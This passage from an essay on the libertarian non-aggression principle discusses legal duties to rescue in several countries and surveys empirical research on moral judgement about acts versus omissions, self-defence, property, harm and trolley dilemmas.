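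The common law makes substantial exceptions to its rule that a stranger has no duty to rescue. Evers describes duties that come from a person's role, such as a parent's duty to a child or a ship's captain's duty to passengers, as well as duties that come from a contract or from creating a danger. In an English case of 1893, the court found that a woman who lived with her elderly aunt, on the aunt's money, had implicitly agreed to care for her. The common law is therefore consistent with Rothbard's view of a stranger at the pond, but it requires a parent to feed a hungry baby, which Rothbard's view does not. Evers wanted to abolish the duties that depend on roles, which he considered relics of feudalism.

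Some other legal systems also require strangers to help:

| Law | Main limits on the duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| German Criminal Code, section 323c | Help must be necessary and reasonable to expect, without substantial danger to the helper or neglect of other important duties | One year in prison |
| French Penal Code, article 223-6 | No risk to the helper or to others | Five years in prison and a €75,000 fine, or more if the person in danger is under 15 |
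| Vermont's Duty to Aid the Endangered Act | No danger to the helper, no conflict with important duties to others, and nobody else already helping | A $100 fine |

These laws are good evidence against the claim that a duty to aid must be limitless. They state who has to act and when the duty stops, and the Vermont statute addresses Hale's worry that several rescuers would get in each other's way. The duty to rescue has not taken away Germans' or French people's control over their own lives. It also doesn't seem to be what leads to a welfare state, since Britain built a large one without ever adopting a general duty to rescue.

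But a country can enforce a law for a long time without being entitled to. Germany and France have also conscripted their young men, and libertarians do not take that as evidence that conscription is just. Likewise, the common law's refusal to punish Beardsley doesn't show that people have a right to let others die. The existence of a rescue law is also little evidence that it saves lives. Many bystanders would probably help anyway, so one would have to compare how often people help in places with and without such laws.

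The Vermont fine is a useful test because it is so small. Someone who believes in an absolute ban on aggression must say that the state commits robbery when it takes $100 from a person who watched a toddler drown. Someone who holds only a presumption against aggression can easily accept the fine if the threat of it might persuade the next passer-by to wade in and save a child.

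## Experiments and surveys on moral judgement

Arguments about the non-aggression principle often rely on assumptions about people's moral judgements, for example that most people would approve of fining someone who watched a toddler drown, or that nearly everyone condemns theft. Huemer bases his whole case for libertarianism on judgements that he thinks almost everybody shares. Psychologists and anthropologists have tested some of these assumptions.

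Supporters of nearly every moral view disapprove of assault and theft, so people can disapprove of both without accepting the non-aggression principle. To accept its absolute version, they would also have to believe that nothing can outweigh the ban on aggression and that nobody may force a stranger to help.

### Harmful acts and harmful omissions

In many places, the law would punish someone who pushed a toddler into a pond but not someone who walked past while she was drowning. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested whether people draw a similar moral distinction. They asked 332 volunteers on a website to judge pairs of stories that differed in only one respect. In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar, so that the man's body slows the boxcar and five people are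 saved. In the other, Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling but chooses not to, for the same reason. Volunteers rated each choice from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory).

In all six pairs of this kind, the volunteers rated the act as less permissible than the omission. The average gap ranged from 0.26 to 1.69 points across the pairs, and was 0.7 points for Evan and Jeff. In 81 per cent of the explanations for these pairs, the volunteers named a difference that could account for their ratings, usually that one person acted and the other did not. In only 2 per cent, they decided on reflection that there was no moral difference.

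The volunteers also judged it worse to push the man off the bridge by hand than to drop him with a lever, but they were less willing to stand by this judgement. In 13 per cent of the explanations for pairs that varied physical contact, they denied that contact made a moral difference. Rothbard would agree, since he would count both acts as aggression.

Most of the volunteers came from the United States, Canada or Britain, and a quarter had formally studied moral philosophy. But later research supports the main finding. In a scenario from a well-known 1991 experiment, a tennis player knows his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the club's salad dressing. He either recommends the dressing or says nothing when his opponent orders it. Jamison, Yay and Feldman, in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the experiment with 313 people, who again judged the recommendation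 more harshly than the silence. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), which combines 21 samples from 13 articles, puts the average gap at 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate difference. The true figure could plausibly be from 0.14 to 0.77, and there are some signs that journals published positive results more readily than negative ones.

These results fit a morality in which attacking people is worse than failing to help them, but they do not show that people reject every enforceable duty to help. Someone who thinks the tennis player did wrong by staying silent, but less wrong than if he had recommended the dressing, could still want the club to expel him or a court to fine him. In economic games where players can punish one another, they punish harmful omissions less than harmful acts, but still substantially. Many players think punishing a harmful omission is as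 fair as punishing a harmful act.

Absolutists may also want to distinguish harm that people intend from harm that they only foresee, so that a tax is aggression but a driver's exhaust is not. Cushman and colleagues tested this distinction too. Their volunteers judged it worse to use a man's body to stop the boxcar than to divert the boxcar onto a track where it would hit him as a side effect. This time only 32 per cent of the explanations could account for the ratings, and in 22 per cent people said they were unsure how to justify them. According to *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, an analysis covering 24,058 participants, the difference is small overall, and some studies did not find it, especially when the story involved no personal contact. Taxation and exhaust seldom involve such contact, so these findings only weakly support treating them differently.

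### Self-defence and emergencies in ten societies

Most of this research covers people in rich Western countries. For *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (2016), Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues interviewed 322 people in ten societies on six continents. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and a village in Ukraine. Participants judged short stories about someone who hit another person, poisoned a well, took a bag or broke a food taboo. They said how bad the act was, whether it deserved punishment and how it would affect the reputation of the person who did it.

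In some of the stories about hitting, the person who struck the blow had an excuse. People in every society accepted self-defence as a legitimate excuse, and they often judged the blow to be about neutral. People in the two Western societies judged it praiseworthy. This is good evidence that people in very different cultures distinguish between starting a fight and fighting back, as the non-aggression principle requires.

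People in every society also excused a man who hit someone to get at a bucket he needed to put out a fire. The person he hit had not attacked anyone, so under an absolute ban on aggression the blow is wrong unless that person was already violating somebody's rights, for instance by keeping the man from his own bucket. Most participants probably excused the blow simply because of the fire. On this point, people seem to agree more with Friedman, who would steal to stop an asteroid, than with Rothbard.

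The societies differed much more over accidents. Across all ten, people were much more likely to give a harsher judgement when an act was intentional, and this effect was strongest for theft. But among the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia and the people of Yasawa Island in Fiji, intent made little or no difference to how people judged some of the most harmful acts. People there might judge a man who took someone else's bag by mistake about as harshly as a thief. The non-aggression principle doesn't settle whether they are right, and libertarians disagree about accidental harm.

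No society studied excused a man for hitting a weak person in the sincere belief that this would toughen him up. Barrett and colleagues suggest that people everywhere may hold others to moral standards those others reject. If so, people treat at least some moral rules as binding on everyone, as defenders of the non-aggression principle do, though this doesn't show which rules actually bind everyone.

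The study had only about 32 people in each society and one story for each excuse, so small details of the wording could have affected the results. In Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber complained of "many serious theoretical and methodological weaknesses". His criticism is a reason for caution about the differences between societies, but the agreement about self-defence and the fire is more secure because it appeared in all ten.

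### Respect for property

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse looked for seven kinds of moral rule in anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies, chosen to represent every major region of the world. They searched 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources for any sign that people considered a type of behaviour morally good or bad.

| Behaviour that people considered good | Societies with evidence, out of 60 |
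|---|---|
| Respecting other people's property | 54 |
| Helping family | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 |
| Deferring to superiors | 35 |
| Being brave | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources fairly | 9 |

Respect for property comes first among the seven values, which seems to favour the libertarian view. Of 962 observations, the only one that did not describe the value concerned as good was a report that the Chuuk of Micronesia admired people who stole openly, because it showed they did not fear the owner. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk described respect for property as good. In 2024 Alfano, Cheong and Curry used a computer program to search for moral vocabulary in material on another 196 societies, and again found most of the seven values in most places.

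A society can respect property without accepting libertarian property rights. Curry and colleagues noticed that societies varied considerably in who could own things and what they could own, which in some places included other people. A slaveholding society that punishes theft would count as respecting property, although it violates self-ownership. Their instructions for classifying the paragraphs also defined respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least". A society that approved of raiding its neighbours could therefore still qualify, even though the non-aggression principle also protects foreigners.

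The survey also found widespread approval of helping family and one's own group. It did not record whether people thought it acceptable to force others to help, so these results do not refute the principle. Nor did it record what people did when two values conflicted, as they might for a villager who believes both that stealing is wrong and that a man with a full barn must feed his hungry cousin.

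The low figure for fairness should also be read with caution, because the researchers counted only cases where people divided something to settle or prevent a dispute, even though the descriptions contained plenty of praise for sharing. They also note that anthropologists may not have recorded every value they came across, so the true figures are probably higher.

None of the seven categories was specifically about refraining from attacking people, as the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out in a comment published with the article. He suspected that walking up to a stranger and punching him in the face would get someone in trouble anywhere in the world. He is probably right, but the survey provides more evidence about theft than about assault.

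Experiments with children come closer to testing homesteading. In *Determining who owns what* (2008), the psychologists Ori Friedman and Karen Neary told preschool children about a boy and a girl who played with the same toy, one after the other. When asked whose toy it was, the children tended to choose whoever had it first. Adults make the same inference. But both groups may only be guessing who already owned the toy, since the owner is often the first to be seen with it, rather than thinking that people *become* owners by being first.

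The habit also seems to depend partly on upbringing. In *Late emergence of the first possession heuristic*, Kanngiesser, Rossano and Tomasello (2015) showed 112 Kikuyu children in Kenya, aged five to nine, videos of two women passing an object between them. The older children were more likely to name the first possessor as the owner, and those aged eight and nine answered much as German five-year-olds did. If respect for first possession were a simple instinct, it would probably appear at about the same age in both places.

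In *The effect of creative labor on property-ownership transfer* (2010), Kanngiesser, Gjersoe and Hood tested a case close to Rothbard's sculptor example. Preschool children and adults borrowed clay figures from an experimenter, who also borrowed some of theirs. Participants were more likely to say that the clay had changed owners when the borrower had made something new from it than when the borrower had only held it or altered it slightly. The effect was stronger in the children. Labour therefore seems to matter to people's ideas of ownership, as Locke and Rothbard thought. But some participants let it override an existing owner's claim, which Rothbard would call theft.

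### What people count as harm

Rothbard wanted the law to ignore harm unless it came from a physical invasion. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2018) argue that ordinary moral judgement works very differently, in that people condemn an act to the extent that they see someone intentionally damaging a vulnerable victim. That damage need not be physical, or even real. For example, a person who condemns an unusual sexual practice may sincerely believe that it damages the people involved, their children or society.

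In an earlier set of experiments, Gray, Schein and Ward (2014) asked people about offences that seemed to have no victim. When people had to answer quickly, they were more likely to say there was a victim. This suggests that they did not invent the victim to defend a view they already held, although a hurried answer could also express general disapproval. Other psychologists deny that all moral judgement depends on harm, and believe that people also condemn disloyalty and impurity for their own sake.

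If Schein and Gray are right, most people's morality is closer to Mill's harm principle than to Rothbard's ban on invasion, and they would condemn a man who ruined a teacher's life with a lie. Schein and Gray's theory also helps explain why public agreement on a harm principle would resolve so few disputes. A supporter and an opponent of banning pornography could agree that the law should prevent only harm but disagree about whether pornography harms anyone.

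People's idea of harm may also be changing. In *Concept Creep*, the psychologist Nick Haslam (2016) found that psychologists had extended the terms abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice to new kinds of cases and to milder ones. "Abuse" once referred mainly to physical and sexual acts, but psychologists now also apply it to emotional cruelty and neglect. "Prejudice" has come to include "microaggressions", small slights that may be unintentional and that Rothbard would not have considered aggression.

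Haslam's original evidence came from the literature on six concepts he had selected, not from a random sample. He and his colleagues later analysed large collections of text by computer and got mixed results. Over several decades, the word "trauma" came to appear in less severe contexts, as he had predicted, but "anxiety" and "depression" came to appear in more severe ones. Widening a concept is not necessarily a mistake. A child whose parents do not feed her is in serious danger, whether or not her grandparents' generation would have called it abuse. But if the meanings of words change, people may answer the same survey question differently without having changed their minds about any particular case.

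### Libertarians and philosophers

*Understanding Libertarian Morality* (Iyer, Koleva and colleagues, 2012) compared 11,994 Americans who called themselves libertarians with liberals and conservatives, using a website that offered psychological questionnaires. The libertarians were mostly white, educated and male. Because visitors chose to take part, the study cannot show what libertarians in general believe. It also did not ask about the non-aggression principle by name, though libertarians might be expected to accept it.

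A short scale measuring support for freedom in how people live included a statement very close to Spencer's law of equal freedom, that everyone should be free to do as they choose so long as they don't infringe "the equal freedom of others". On this scale, scored from 0 to 5, libertarians averaged 4.47, liberals 3.89 and conservatives 3.51, so all three groups were fairly sympathetic. On economic freedom, such as a right to enjoy one's business profits as one sees fit, libertarians averaged 4.27 and conservatives 3.88, but liberals only 2.32. People can evidently approve of equal freedom in general and disagree about what it implies for property.

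Libertarians gave less weight than the other groups to whether someone suffered. This fits a theory that forbids invasion rather than harm. But libertarians also reported feeling less sympathy for people in trouble, so the difference may partly reflect temperament. Iyer and colleagues suggest that people who strongly dislike being told what to do are more likely to find libertarian ideas attractive. That may be true, but it doesn't count against the ideas, any more than liberals' greater sympathy counts against theirs.

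The most awkward result for the absolute view comes from six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Followers of an absolute ban on aggression should refuse every time, but the 616 libertarians who answered were slightly more willing to make the sacrifice than liberals and moderately more willing than conservatives. The difference from liberals seems to arise mainly because more of the libertarians were men, since it was small and statistically uncertain within each sex. Even so, there was no sign that libertarians were stricter than other people about using force against the innocent.

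Self-described libertarians were more inclined than conservatives to agree with statements such as "What is ethical varies from one situation and society to another". Many of them may therefore not regard non-aggression, or any other rule, as an objective truth that binds everyone.

Few professional philosophers are libertarians. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey invited 7,685 philosophers who work in English-speaking countries or publish in English, and 1,785 completed it. Of those who answered the question on political philosophy, 13 per cent accepted or leaned towards libertarianism, 44 per cent egalitarianism and 27 per cent communitarianism. The survey also found that 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are moral truths, so the low support for libertarianism does not seem to come from doubt that such truths exist.

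In *Editors' thoughts*, the survey's organisers, Bourget and Chalmers, accept the complaint that its answer options were often neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. An egalitarian could also believe in a strong presumption against aggression, which the survey did not ask about. The people who replied may also differ from the three-quarters who did not.

Two questions about runaway trolleys, both involving acts that Rothbard would presumably have forbidden, are more informative about an absolute ban. When turning a trolley onto a side track would kill one person and save five, 63 per cent of the philosophers said one should turn it and 13 per cent said one should not. When stopping the trolley meant pushing a man off a bridge, only 22 per cent said one should push him and 56 per cent said one should not, with the rest giving other answers in both cases.

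The public's answers follow a similar pattern. Awad and colleagues (2020) put such dilemmas to 70,000 people in 42 countries. About 81 per cent accepted turning the trolley and about 51 per cent accepted pushing the man. In every country, more people accepted the first than the second. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007), a large online study, had also found that judgements about when people may harm the innocent varied little by gender, age, education or religion. Most people seem to think that force against innocent people is sometimes justified, but only for a strong reason, especially when it would use their bodies as tools.

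### Agreement as evidence

The non-aggression principle could be false even if everyone accepted it. For centuries, people in many societies agreed that slavery was acceptable, and they were wrong. Agreement is better evidence when people reach it independently and are good at judging the matter. For example, a hundred people who each saw a car crash are more convincing than a hundred who read about it in the same newspaper.

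People may share moral beliefs for reasons that have nothing to do with their truth. Curry and colleagues think that respect for property spread because it settles disputes without a fight. If two animals want the same piece of food, both may do better if the newcomer backs down than if they injure each other. Evolution could favour this habit whether or not the first possessor had a moral right to the food. Belief in property rights could therefore be almost universal even if nobody had a natural right to anything. This explanation does not show that property rights are mistaken, and avoiding fights is a good reason to have them.

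Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinction between acts and omissions also affects non-moral judgements, and that this helps to explain its influence on moral judgement. People may blame Evan more than Jeff partly because they see Evan as more of a cause of the man's death. If so, the experiments are not evidence of a special moral insight into the difference between harming and failing to help. A libertarian could reply that courts should consider who caused a death.

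Moral judgements also depend partly on wording. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* combines 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, on whether people judge the same choice differently when it is described in positive or negative terms, such as lives saved or lives lost. The wording changed judgements by about half a standard deviation, or about a fifth of one after a correction for unpublished results. A survey asking whether the government may "take people's money by force" would probably get different answers from one asking whether it may "collect taxes", even though a libertarian thinks they are the same thing.

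These doubts apply to everyone's intuitions, including the belief that one must save a drowning child, so they do not favour either side. They matter most to people whose only argument is an appeal to intuition. If Hoppe's proof worked, he could dismiss an unfavourable survey, just as a mathematician can ignore a poll about a theorem. Someone who appeals to common sense cannot, because a premise that most people reject is not common sense.

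Huemer's version of the appeal fits the evidence fairly well. He relies only on a presumption against aggression, and people in very different places condemn theft, excuse self-defence and make exceptions in emergencies. His opponents can still point out that people widely value helping their families and groups, and that many would punish harmful omissions.

An absolutist has a harder task, because if widespread condemnation of theft is evidence that theft is wrong, then widespread acceptance of hitting someone to reach a fire bucket is evidence that such a blow can be right. Someone who accepts the first judgement and rejects the second needs a reason to think that people's judgements are reliable in the case of theft but not in the case of the fire.
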